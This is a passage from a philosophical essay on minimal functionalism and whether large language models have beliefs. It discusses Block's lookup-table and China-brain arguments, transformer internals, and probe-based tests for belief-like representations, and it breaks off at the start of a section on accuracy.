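# Minimal functionalism and whether language models can have beliefs and other propositional attitudes

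## Propositional attitudes, functionalism and how a language model produces text

Minimal functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a system believes something if it has an internal state that has the right content and plays a small core of the role that beliefs play, whatever the system is made of and whether or not it is conscious. People are interested in the view today largely because of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) list minimal functionalism among the accounts of belief that fit their experiments on such models.

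Suppose someone asks a language model when the hardware shop closes, and it answers six o'clock. Does the model believe this, or does it only produce the words? A recording on the shop's telephone line can give the same answer without believing anything. A neighbour who gives that answer does believe it, and her belief also shows in what she does. She sets off at twenty to six, tells a friend at seven that it is too late to go, and changes her mind when she sees a new notice in the window. The recording and the neighbour both give the correct answer, so a correct answer alone does not show which of them the model resembles.

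Philosophers disagree widely about such cases, partly over the models themselves and partly over what a belief is. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe positions ranging from outright denial to realism. Sceptics regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category error or, at best, a useful pretence. Cappelen and Dever, who are realists, argue that people reliably recognise an answer when they get one, that models do answer questions, and that answering makes no sense without beliefs and intentions.

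### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition because they mean the same thing. A propositional attitude is a mental state that relates a subject to a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form for reporting one as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence that expresses the proposition. For example, Ada may believe that the shop closes at six, while her brother hopes that it does, her neighbour doubts it and a friend supposes it for the sake of argument. All four attitudes relate to the same proposition, which philosophers call their content.

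Belief also comes in degrees. Someone who thinks closing time is three times as likely to be six o'clock as not has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.75 that it is six o'clock.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) explains why interpreting an AI system requires all of these distinctions. Finding that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system doesn't show whether it represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if an observer identifies the whole proposition, the system could believe it, have it as a goal, assign it a probability or merely suppose it. Similarly, a model writing a short story about a shop that closes at six has to keep track of the closing time, but nobody would conclude that it believes any real shop keeps those hours.

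Philosophers usually distinguish a belief from a desire with the same content by direction of fit. The usual illustration comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up with the same words on them. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary. If the shopper came for butter and picked up margarine, he needs to change what is in the basket.

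Beliefs are like the detective's list because they ought to match the world, while desires are like the shopper's list because the world has to change to match them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* draws the same distinction by saying that a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the subject wants it. Someone who believes that a shop is open when it is shut has made a mistake, but someone who only wanted it to be open has not. Philosophers disagree about how much a theory can rest on this image, and Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject accounts that base the distinction on it.

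Most of what a person believes plays no part in what she is thinking at the moment. Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even while he is asleep, and philosophers call this a dispositional (or standing) belief. A belief is occurrent when it comes to mind and plays a part in the person's thinking. Tacit belief is a looser category, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates with the proposition that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. Few people have ever considered it, but anyone would agree at once, because it follows so easily from what they already believe. In the same way, Ada can believe that the shop is shut at seven, at eight and at nine without storing a separate belief for each hour.

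Chalmers suggests that occurrent attitudes in a neural network would lie in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each text it processes. Chalmers also suggests that dispositional attitudes would lie in its weights, the numbers learned in training, which stay fixed while the model runs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein make the same distinction and look for representations of the world in the activations.

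The suggestion works well for a fact that a model learns in training, such as the capital of France. It works less well for a small shop's hours when the user has pasted the shop's web page into the conversation. The weights may hold no information about those hours, and any state the model has about them depends on text that will be gone when the conversation ends.

### Functionalism

Something is a pause button if pressing it while music plays stops the music, and pressing it again starts the music from the same place. Some pause buttons are pieces of plastic, some are areas of a touchscreen, and on many computers the space bar is one. They have no material or shape in common. Block (1996) makes the same point in *What is functionalism?* with carburettors and kidneys. A carburettor, for example, is whatever mixes fuel and air in an engine.

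Functionalism extends this way of thinking to the mind. It holds that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its functional role, meaning the pattern of causes and effects that links it to inputs, other internal states and outputs. Ada's belief about the shop typically comes from something like reading the sign on the door, combines with her other beliefs and her desires, and leads her to set off in time.

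Block shows how exact such a definition can be with a toy machine that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. The machine has two states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1. If it is in S1 and receives a 1, it emits "Odd" and moves to S2. If it is in S2 and receives a 1, it emits "Even" and moves back to S1. A definition of S1 then needs only these relations:

x is in S1 ⇔ ∃P ∃Q [ (P with input 1 → "Odd", then Q) ∧ (Q with input 1 → "Even", then P) ∧ x is in P ]

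In words, there are two states that lead to each other and to the outputs in this pattern, and x is in the one that yields "Odd". The definition doesn't specify whether the machine runs on gears or transistors. David Lewis, an American philosopher, applied the same technique to psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains that his method is to take a theory of how mental states interact, replace every mental term in it with a variable, and count a creature as having those mental states if it has some set of states that interact in just that way. This defines belief and desire together, each partly in terms of the other.

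Block argues that a physical system is a real instance of the machine only if it would also have followed the machine's table for inputs it did not receive. Without this condition, a definition this abstract would seem too easy to satisfy. Block imagines shouting "one" at a bucket of water twice. Someone could pair the bucket's physical condition at the first shout with S1 and the heat it gives off with "Odd", then do the same for the second shout with S2 and "Even". The bucket would then match the machine's steps in counting to two, but nothing guarantees that the same states would have led to what the table lists if the input had been different. Similarly, a large neural network computes so many numbers that a researcher may well find some pattern among them that matches a list of facts, but the match alone does not mean that the pattern plays any role in what the network does.

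Functionalism developed in opposition to two earlier theories. One was logical behaviourism, which held that a statement about someone's mental state means the same as one about how she is disposed to behave. Critics pointed out that no belief leads to any particular behaviour on its own. Ada, who believes that the shop closes at six, hurries there if she needs screws and stays at home if she does not. If she wants a rival to find the door locked, she tells him it closes at seven. Functionalists still connect belief to behaviour, but they hold that a belief affects what a person does in combination with her other mental states.

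This lets functionalists distinguish two systems that behave alike. In 1981 Block described an imaginary machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table of all possible exchanges. A behaviourist has little reason to deny that it has a mind. A functionalist can object that nothing inside Blockhead combines with anything else in the way that a belief combines with other beliefs and with desires. Language models are not literally Blockheads. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models produce text found nowhere in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise.

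The identity theory, the other rival, holds that each type of mental state is identical to a type of neural state. If pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, then nothing without such fibres can feel pain, however similar its behaviour and inner organisation. Functionalists object that this is chauvinistic. They hold that mental states are multiply realisable, meaning that different physical states can play the same role in different creatures, as states of neurons do in a person and states of silicon might in an android. Under functionalism, then, running on computer chips does not prevent a language model from having beliefs.

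*AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on systems built around language models, argues that functionalism cannot settle whether a system has beliefs or other propositional attitudes until someone specifies the role those states must play. The paper considers two ways to specify it. One takes the role from common-sense platitudes, such as that people do what they believe will get them what they want, and these systems appear to fill that role more or less directly. The other, psychofunctionalism, takes the role from scientific psychology, and its adherents may deny that these systems qualify because the systems differ so much from people internally.

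How rich the role must be matters just as much. A thermostat has one state that represents the current temperature and another that represents the target temperature, and together they switch the heating on. Chalmers calls these "generalized propositional attitudes", though he allows that a thermostat may have no attitudes in the ordinary sense. A definition that requires nothing richer would count thermostats as believers.

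### From prompt to next word

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that predicts what follows a stretch of text. Given the prompt "The shop closes at", the model first splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a vector for each token, a long list of numbers called an embedding. At this stage the vector for "closes" is the same whether a shop, a wound or a debate is closing.

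From here on, each token position has a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Each of the network's many stacked layers computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them, so information from an early layer can remain available to a late one.

A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head works out how relevant that position and every earlier one are, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and brings over a blend of information in those proportions. At "closes", one head might put most of its weight on "shop", after which the vector at "closes" carries the information that the thing closing is a shop. Many heads work side by side in every layer, and each can specialise in a different relation between words. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. If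 small normalising steps are left out, a layer performs two updates on the vector x at position i:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ≤ᵢ aₕ(i, j) · Vₕxⱼ

xᵢ ← xᵢ + F(xᵢ)

Here aₕ(i, j) is the weight that head h at position i gives to position j, Vₕ is a matrix that selects what the head carries across, and F is the feed-forward layer. Training fixes Vₕ, F and the rule for computing the weights a. The values of x are activations and change with every prompt. Researchers looking for a belief in the network can examine the whole running vector at some position or the contribution of a single head. Mendozza and Søgaard examined both with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from the activations.

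After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For example, "six" might get 0.6 and "five" 0.2, with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. The program then selects one token. It can always take the most probable, but often it samples, drawing a token at random according to these probabilities. It appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

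With these made-up figures, plain sampling would print "five" in about one run out of five, from the same weights and the same activations. So a single printed answer is a poor guide to whatever state produced it. The 0.6 can't simply be read as the model's credence either, because "six", "6" and "18:00" are different tokens or strings of tokens that would express the same proposition, and they split the probability between them. Keeling and Street, whose argument Millière and Buckner report, see no good way to derive a credence in a proposition from the probability of a token.

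### Base models, assistants and agents

The word "model" covers three different things. One is the base model, a transformer that has only been pretrained. During pretraining, the training program shows the network the beginning of a text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, the network is given the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* up to "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own" and learns to put more probability on "way". After training on trillions of words, the network is excellent at continuing texts. It will continue a timetable as a timetable and a conspiracy theory as a conspiracy theory, because pretraining rewards likely continuations and puts no direct pressure on the network to represent what is true.

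Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the base model further on examples of good replies to requests, and then on ratings, from people or other AI systems, that favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Many recent models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. If a user asks when the shop closes, an assistant answers, but a base model may well continue with more questions of the same kind, as if the text were a questionnaire.

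An agent is a larger system that contains a language model. Developers build one by connecting an assistant to tools such as a web browser, to databases and often to a memory, and letting it run for many steps towards a goal. An agent asked to get a parcel to the hardware shop today might look up the opening hours, save a note that the shop closes at six and book a courier for five. Such an agent finds the closing time, stores it and acts on it, which shows much more of a belief's usual role than a one-line answer does.

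It also has a new location, because the note is an ordinary English sentence in a file, outside both the weights and the activations. *AI Wellbeing* relies on this feature of language agents, and its remark that "their language of thought is English" is meant literally. If somebody edits the note to read "four", the agent may well bring the courier forward the next time it reads the file, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

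## What minimal functionalism requires of a believer

When somebody edits the parcel agent's note, the agent changes its plans, much as Ada does when she sees a new notice in the shop window. Whether the note counts as a belief depends on how much of Ada's case a definition of belief requires. The phrase "minimal functionalism" suggests that it should require rather little, but no established school of philosophy goes by that name. Mendozza and Søgaard use the phrase in an abstract, but they don't define it there or name anyone who holds the view. The requirements have to come from older functionalist writing, and another philosopher could reasonably list slightly different ones.

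### Turning platitudes into a definition

Functionalists can start from what everybody already knows about beliefs and desires. Anyone who knows that Jay wants to avoid Sally, to adapt an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and that he has just heard where she will be, expects him to stay away. David Lewis proposed to define mental states from platitudes of this kind. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, quotes him as admitting only what everyone knows, and what everyone knows that everyone else knows. A very short collection for belief might run as follows:

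- Someone who reads a clear notice that p tends to believe that p.
- Someone who believes that p, and believes that if p then q, tends to believe that q.
- Someone who wants g, and believes that doing A will bring g about, tends to do A unless she wants something else more.

The next step is to join these into one long sentence, the theory T. Some of its words, such as "notice" and "doing A", describe inputs and outputs that an observer can identify without knowing any psychology. "Believes" and "wants" are the words that need defining. Lewis's method, which builds on a technique of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, puts variables in their place:

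T(believing, wanting; inputs, outputs)

∃B ∃D T(B, D; inputs, outputs)

x believes that p ⇔ ∃B ∃D [ T(B, D; inputs, outputs) ∧ x stands in B to p ]

In words, x believes that p if and only if there are two kinds of state, B and D, which interact with each other, with notices and with actions as T describes, and x is in a state of kind B with the content p. The definition is not circular, because its right-hand side does not use the word "believes".

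Block tries the method on a deliberately silly theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Once the mental words are removed, being in pain means being in a state that skin damage causes and that in turn causes both "Ouch" and a second state, which wrinkles the brow. An engineer could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "Ouch" and two suitable internal states. The machine would satisfy the definition but feel nothing. T is easier to satisfy the fewer platitudes it contains, which is an obvious danger for any minimal account.

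A long theory has the opposite fault. It is also common sense that people who believe they have been insulted get angry, and that people who believe they are in danger feel afraid. If all of this goes into T, a creature that never gets angry or afraid may have no beliefs at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty with pain, since a theory that defines pain and belief together may imply that people who cannot feel pain do not share some of our beliefs. Some platitudes are also false, so Lewis required only that most of the platitudes hold. He and the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker also suggested that a creature could count as a believer by realising the theory approximately, or by realising a "defining" subset of it.

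Minimal functionalism makes most sense as a proposal about that subset. It keeps a few platitudes about how beliefs arise and what they do, and drops those about anger, fear and pain. According to the encyclopedia, it is hard to say which platitudes belong in a defining subset and which are incidental, and minimal functionalism faces the same difficulty.

Functionalists also require that only one set of states in any one individual fits the definition. This condition matters for neural networks. If two unrelated patterns of activation in a model both fitted T, one with the content that the shop closes at six and the other with the content that it closes at five, the definition would not determine which the model believes.

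### The four clauses

On this reconstruction, a system believes that p if it has an internal state that meets four conditions.

1. Content: the state represents that p.
2. Evidence: suitable evidence for or against p tends to produce, strengthen, weaken or remove the state.
3. Inference: the state combines with other states of the same kind to produce further ones.
4. Guidance: the state helps to determine what the system does, in a way that depends on the system's goals.

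Ada's state has the right content if it represents that the shop closes at six, rather than that it opens at six or closes at five. The state's role may partly explain why it has this content. According to conceptual role semantics, a state has the content p if its links to other states mirror the logical and practical relations between p and other propositions. Ada's state leads her to conclude that the shop will be shut at seven and that a visit at half past five is safe, as a state with the content "it closes at six" should.

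But a belief's role does not fully determine its content. Imagine an exact double of Ada in another town, with an identical shop and an identical sign in the window. The same things go on inside both women, but each has a belief about her own shop, so if one shop changes its hours without changing the sign, only one of them is mistaken. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the same point with Twin Earth, a planet where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Block concludes that a defensible functionalism can cover only "narrow" states, which are fixed by what is inside the person. A functionalist account of belief therefore needs a separate clause for content, and a theory of representation to determine when a state meets it. Goldstein and Levinstein survey informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories. Teleosemantic theories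 tie what a state represents to its function.

Ada meets the evidence clause because she would have believed something else if the sign had read "five", and because she changes her mind when she sees a new notice. Her belief does not respond to every mention of a closing time. If a friend tells her he dreamt the shop closed at four, she still believes it closes at six. If a state in a language model appeared whenever the words "closes at six" did, whether on a shop's web page or in a fairy tale, it would be responding to the words rather than the evidence.

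A state does not have to last to count as a belief. Block points out that a system can have a functional organisation even if it exists only for an instant, because that organisation depends on how the system would respond to other inputs. So a model's state about a pasted web page can qualify even though it disappears when the conversation ends.

The inference clause concerns what Ada can work out. From the closing time and a twenty-minute walk, she concludes that she must leave by twenty to six. At seven, she looks at the clock and concludes from the same closing time that a friend is too late. A single state contributes to both conclusions. She need not be a perfect logician, and she may well forget to ask whether the hours are different on a public holiday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the American philosopher Brian Loar thought that the rational principles governing belief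 were quite weak. One example is that people cannot in general hold obviously contradictory beliefs.

The parcel agent shows what the guidance clause adds. If the agent is told to deliver the parcel while the shop is open, it should read its note and book a courier for five. It should read the same note but book the courier for half past six if it is told to leave the parcel with the caretaker after everyone has gone home. If it books five o'clock both times, the note is triggering a routine regardless of the goal. The clause also makes desire part of the account again, because a system with no goals could not meet it, no matter how much information it held.

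None of the clauses mentions neurons, a body, feelings or the ability to talk. A dog that has learnt when the butcher throws out scraps could meet them all.

### A conversation from a lookup table

Blockhead, an imaginary machine that answers from a lookup table, is the best-known demonstration that a system can give correct answers without meeting the clauses. Block uses it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to argue against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies.

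Two people could type only finitely many strings of letters in an hour, so there are only finitely many hour-long typed conversations. Block imagines a large, clever team listing every conversation in which one party responds sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. If the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine finds those that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.

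Nobody could build this machine. Even if the interrogator had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each of ten turns, the programmers would need to supply about 10³⁰ final replies. But the machine is possible in principle, and Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

The interrogator asks what time the hardware shop closes, and the machine prints "Six." They then say that the walk takes twenty minutes and ask when to leave, and it prints "Twenty to six." If the interrogator mentions a new notice giving the closing time as five, the machine's later replies move an hour earlier. From outside, the machine seems to respond to evidence, draw inferences and give advice suited to the interrogator's goal.

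Programmers typed each of those replies in advance. The machine keeps its place in the conversation, but no part of it carries the closing time from one answer to the next. If someone changed "Six" to "Five" in one stored conversation, the machine would give the wrong hour and then, two lines later, still recommend leaving at twenty to six. If someone painted a five over the six on the shop's sign, however, Ada's answer, her departure time and her advice to friends would all change together. The machine fails the inference clause because nothing in it combines with anything else to produce a conclusion; the programmers did the inferring when they wrote the replies. It also has trouble with the content clause, since it has no separate state about the closing time.

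Block compares his lookup-table machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess. Block says that if engineers instead gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own rather than its makers'. Nobody writes a language model's replies in advance, so the comparison with Jones doesn't straightforwardly apply to it. But training may have given the model either general mechanisms or a great many narrow ones that only look general, and the lookup table shows why sensible replies alone are not enough to tell which.

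One published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner processes. If that is right, a good enough behavioural test would make it unnecessary to examine those processes. Block himself considers one such behavioural weakness, that a machine whose programmers finished work last year cannot discuss this year's news. He answers that an intelligent castaway could not either. It is hard to think of anything an interrogator could type within the hour that the programmers could not, in principle, have foreseen.

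We can look at how a system works inside without requiring it to work the way humans do. Block also imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology works on different engineering principles. For instance, one design might reason directly in English sentences, while another might first translate them into a logical notation. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. The inference clause is just as permissive, since it requires states to combine but doesn't specify how.

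### Whether a thermostat really fails

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The bend varies with the temperature, so on some theories it represents the temperature, if only crudely. This variation is also a simple form of responding to evidence. The bend's effect depends on the dial setting. At eighteen degrees, the strip turns the heating on if the dial is at twenty and leaves it off if the dial is at sixteen. So the thermostat meets three of the clauses in a rudimentary way.

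The thermostat fails the inference clause because the bend of its strip combines only with the position of the dial. It cannot combine "it is eighteen degrees" with "the window is open" to reach a further conclusion. A newer model with a window sensor might detect that the window is open and the temperature is falling, calculate that heating the room would be a waste, and delay heating. If that counts as inference, some household gadgets have beliefs. If it doesn't, the clause must specify how many other states a belief has to combine with and how varied they must be.

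The functionalist literature doesn't supply a threshold of complexity for belief. Block's simple example is a machine that sells Coke for a dime. In its first state, it gives a Coke for a dime, and a nickel moves it into a second state. In the second state, it gives a Coke for another nickel, or a Coke and a nickel in change for a dime. One could crudely call the first state a desire for a dime and the second a desire for a nickel. Block adds that no functionalist would say that a Coke machine desires anything, because functionalists make such claims only about something much more complex. But complexity comes in degrees, and belief does too on the minimal account. The old thermostat falls below any sensible threshold, although it comes closer to having a belief about the temperature than the lookup table does to having one about the shop.

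### What other theories would add or drop

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. It goes back to the American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they thought that we attribute beliefs to make sense of what someone does in light of what it would be rational to do. On this view, a belief need not correspond to any particular internal state that causes the behaviour. Many functionalists reply that common-sense psychology describes how people behave under ideal conditions, as Boyle's law does for gases, and that such a description can still be about causes.

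For someone typing questions to the lookup-table machine, treating it as Aunt Bertha is by far the best way to predict its replies. Interpretationism therefore seems to imply that the machine has beliefs, unless interpretationists add a condition about its internal workings. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that the view attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, thinks that language models have only a limited range of mental states even on the theory most favorable to them.

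Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that interpretability research should start from behaviour. They object that methods that match a model's internal representations or circuits to everyday mental categories are too fragile. A minimal functionalist can agree with much of this, because no one can tell whether a state guides output without observing the output. But the lookup table gives her a reason to look beyond behaviour as well.

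The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of someone who believes it. He calls his position superficialism because the deeper machinery that produces this pattern doesn't matter. Unlike minimal functionalism, it doesn't require a single internal state, and it includes felt reactions, such as surprise at finding the door locked. It is well suited to mixed cases. Suppose an agent tells its user that the shop closes at six but books couriers as if it closed at seven. Superficialists can simply say that the agent partly fits the profile of a believer. A minimal functionalist would want to know whether one state produces both the statement and the bookings or two separate states do.

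Representationalism, by contrast, is stricter about a system's internal states. To believe that the shop closes at six, a system must have an internal representation with that content and use it as beliefs are used. In the best-known version, developed by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, these representations are like sentences in a language of thought. Minimal functionalism is close to this view because it also requires a state with content, but the state need not have parts that correspond to "shop" and "six". The parcel agent's note meets Fodor's stricter requirement too, since it is a sentence. The four conditions for a belief-like representation that Herrmann and Levinstein propose in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* are also representationalist.

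Psychofunctionalism adds the most requirements, because it takes the role of a belief from scientific psychology, and that role may include findings about people that few people know. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the decay of memory traces, which stress and emotion affect in distinctive ways. If the role of a belief includes something like this, a language model may not qualify however well it reasons, because its weights do not fade between conversations. Critics call this chauvinistic, which is also the charge functionalists make against the identity theory. Many psychofunctionalists don't mind, because they think only creatures with a psychology like ours should count as sharing our mental states.

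Cappelen and Dever (2025) use none of these theories to argue that ChatGPT has a mind, and they say explicitly that they are not functionalists. In what they call the Hog Argument, they start from the observation that models answer questions. They then infer beliefs and intentions using "holistic network" assumptions, according to which mental capacities come connected. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They reply to several opponents, including an "atomist", who resists the links between capacities, and a "humanist".

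For a functionalist, the weak point is the observation at the start. The lookup-table machine also seems to answer questions. If answering requires belief, then either the machine has beliefs or it only appears to answer. If it only appears to answer, then an observer can't always tell from the conversation whether something is answering, and has to know something about how it produces its words. Cappelen and Dever could respond that nobody will ever meet such a machine, and that fallible ordinary observations can still be good evidence. That seems fair as a point about evidence, but it leaves open what would make the observation true.

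### The objection that the account is too liberal

Block's main objection to functionalism is that it implies that things without minds have them, a problem he calls liberalism. He imagines a human-like body whose hollow head contains a group of little men following instructions. A card on the wall shows the system's current state, and lights show input from the sense organs. Each man has one trivial job. For example, if the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man presses output button 191 and changes the card to M. Together, the men carry out a machine table that describes a real person, so the body reacts exactly as that person would.

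In a larger version, a billion people in China each have a two-way radio, satellites display the state card, and together they control an artificial body for an hour. Functionalists who identify mental states with states of such a table must say that this system has every mental state the person has. Block thinks there is reason to doubt that it has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything.

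He concedes that intuitions of this kind are unreliable, and that a brain, a lump of "quivering gray stuff", does not look like a likely home for feelings either, but he answers that we know from our own case that brains can have them. The system of little men also differs from a brain in that somebody set it up to imitate a person, so the best explanation of its screams is that it was built to reproduce ours. Similarly, developers train language models on what people write, so when a model types "I believe the shop closes at six", the imitation of human writers could explain the sentence whether or not the model has the belief. This is a reason to doubt what a model says about itself, but a weaker reason to doubt evidence that some state inside the model meets the four clauses.

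Block is more willing to attribute beliefs than feelings to a system run by little men. Suppose the little men carried out every process that a true psychology would describe, not just a person's outward reactions. One of them might store a sentence-like object, and if remembering consists in storing such an object, there would be good reason to say that the whole system remembers. This concession gives a minimal functionalist only limited support, because Block makes it about a system that shares all of human psychology, and the minimal account requires only a small part of it. Block thinks a version of functionalism can avoid liberalism only by becoming chauvinist, and the minimal version doesn't try to avoid liberalism by requiring more of human psychology.

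A defender can reply that belief is less demanding than Block's examples suggest. Grzankowski and colleagues defend this kind of position in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). They treat the everyday practice of attributing mental states as a defeasible basis for attributing them to language models, meaning that it counts in favour unless something overturns it. They extend this only to states that can be understood in metaphysically undemanding terms, such as knowledge, belief and desire, and urge greater caution about consciousness. On their approach, discovering a lookup table inside a chatbot would naturally count as overturning the attribution.

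Concepts differ in how far they depend on what goes on inside a thing. A man is drunk only if alcohol has affected his nervous system, so acting drunk is not enough. A person keeps an appointment just by turning up at the agreed time. If "belief" were like "keeping an appointment", the lookup table would believe that the shop closes at six, and if it were like "drunk", nothing without a brain could believe anything. Minimal functionalism puts belief between the two, because it holds that belief depends on a system's internal organisation but not on what the system is made of. This implies that some very simple systems have a few very simple beliefs. That is a real drawback, but it is easier to accept once it is clear that a heating controller could believe the window is open without having any other thought about windows or minding that the room is cold.

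### The objection that belief requires consciousness

Some philosophers, including John Searle and Galen Strawson, hold that thoughts, beliefs and desires have a felt character, as pains do. If belief requires this felt character, a system that meets all four clauses but feels nothing has no beliefs.

The usual reply is that beliefs can be dispositional. Ada keeps her belief about the shop through a dreamless night, when she experiences nothing. The objector can answer that Ada would have the conscious thought if someone woke her and asked, so her belief consists at least partly in being disposed to have certain experiences. *AI Wellbeing* doubts that such experiential dispositions belong in an account of belief. Everyday cases make this doubt easy to share. Two customers who are equally sure that the shop closes at six may find it shut at half past five. One feels a jolt of surprise, while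 the other shrugs and goes home. Few people would say that the second had less of a belief. But both customers are conscious, so the comparison doesn't show whether something that never feels anything can have beliefs.

Block gives a different argument for treating belief and feeling separately. It seems possible that grass gives one person the colour sensation that fire hydrants give another, even though the two react alike in every way. He imagines identical twins, one of whom has colour-inverting lenses put in his eyes at birth. Both grow up normally, and at twenty-one they have the same functional organisation.

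Belief doesn't seem to allow such a swap. Suppose one twin believes that the shop closes at six and the library at five, and the other believes the reverse. If both need screws at half past five, the first sets off for the shop and the second stays at home. Block finds it hard to see how two people could differ in this way and still be functionally equivalent. So what someone believes appears to depend on functional organisation in a way that the quality of an experience does not.

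This argument is about which beliefs a believer has, and it helps less with whether something is a believer at all. An objector could accept everything Block says about the twins and still insist that both must be conscious to have any beliefs. A minimal functionalist can respond that the four clauses pick out a state that explains what beliefs are meant to explain, whether or not it comes with experience. Someone who reserves the word "belief" for conscious beings could then accept the functionalist's account of what this state does and call it something else.

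That response does not work against objectors who think that nothing can represent the world without consciousness. On their view, a state in an unconscious machine is about a shop only in the way a printed timetable is about trains, because people read it that way. The machine would then fail the content clause, and calling its states by another name would not help. To answer this version of the objection, a minimal functionalist needs a theory of representation that does not appeal to consciousness.

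## Four tests for a belief-like state

The four clauses describe what a belief does, but a researcher studying a model's activations needs something to measure. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The more fully a representation inside a model meets them, the more helpful they think it is to call it belief-like. They focus on how beliefs track the truth and guide action, and set aside whether a model's words refer to anything in the world.

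### Why they look inside the model

Economists and decision theorists often measure what people believe by offering them bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether Ada thinks the shop is more likely to close at six than the library is to close at five. He can offer her either a dollar if the shop closes at six or a dollar if the library closes at five, and see which bet she takes.

To get a number, he can ask her to announce a probability x that the shop closes at six, and pay her according to the Brier score. She receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it does close at six and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If her real credence is c, her expected payment is:

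c[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − c)[1 − x²] = 1 − c(1 − c) − (x − c)²

Only the last term depends on what she announces, and it is zero if x equals c. If her credence is 0.75, she can expect to earn about 81 cents by announcing 0.75 but only 75 cents by announcing that she is certain. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, as here, a person expects to earn the most by announcing her actual credence and less by announcing anything else.

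All this assumes that Ada wants the money. A model can't receive any, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it would care about money even if it had a bank account. In 2024, they also thought models did too little, and had preferences too unclear, for anyone to infer their beliefs from their choices. Asking a model for its credence has problems too. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research suggesting that the credences models report break basic axioms of probability.

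On the other hand, researchers can see every weight and activation in a model they have access to. They can change one activation, run the same prompt again and compare the outputs, because the first run doesn't affect the second. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and that the model uses to produce its output. The usual tool is a probe, which receives the activations but not the prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using a probe to judging from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim she is considering. The four conditions help to decide whether a probe has found such a tag.

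Later work suggests that behaviour reveals more than they expected. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If a model gives two groups of patients the same probability but its decisions pick out the sicker ones, it is using information that its stated probability leaves out. Researchers don't need to know the model's preferences to run this test, as long as those preferences depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues found some unreported information, but little in the strongest models.

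Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers about a case and used it to predict the rest. This worked well for the most capable models. Both papers cover only problems with one yes-or-no unknown, and neither identifies the internal state behind the answers, which a minimal functionalist needs to find.

### Accuracy

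A representation is accurate if the answers the probe reads from it are mostly correct about things the model should have learned. If the probe returns credences instead of "true" or "false", they should score well under a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

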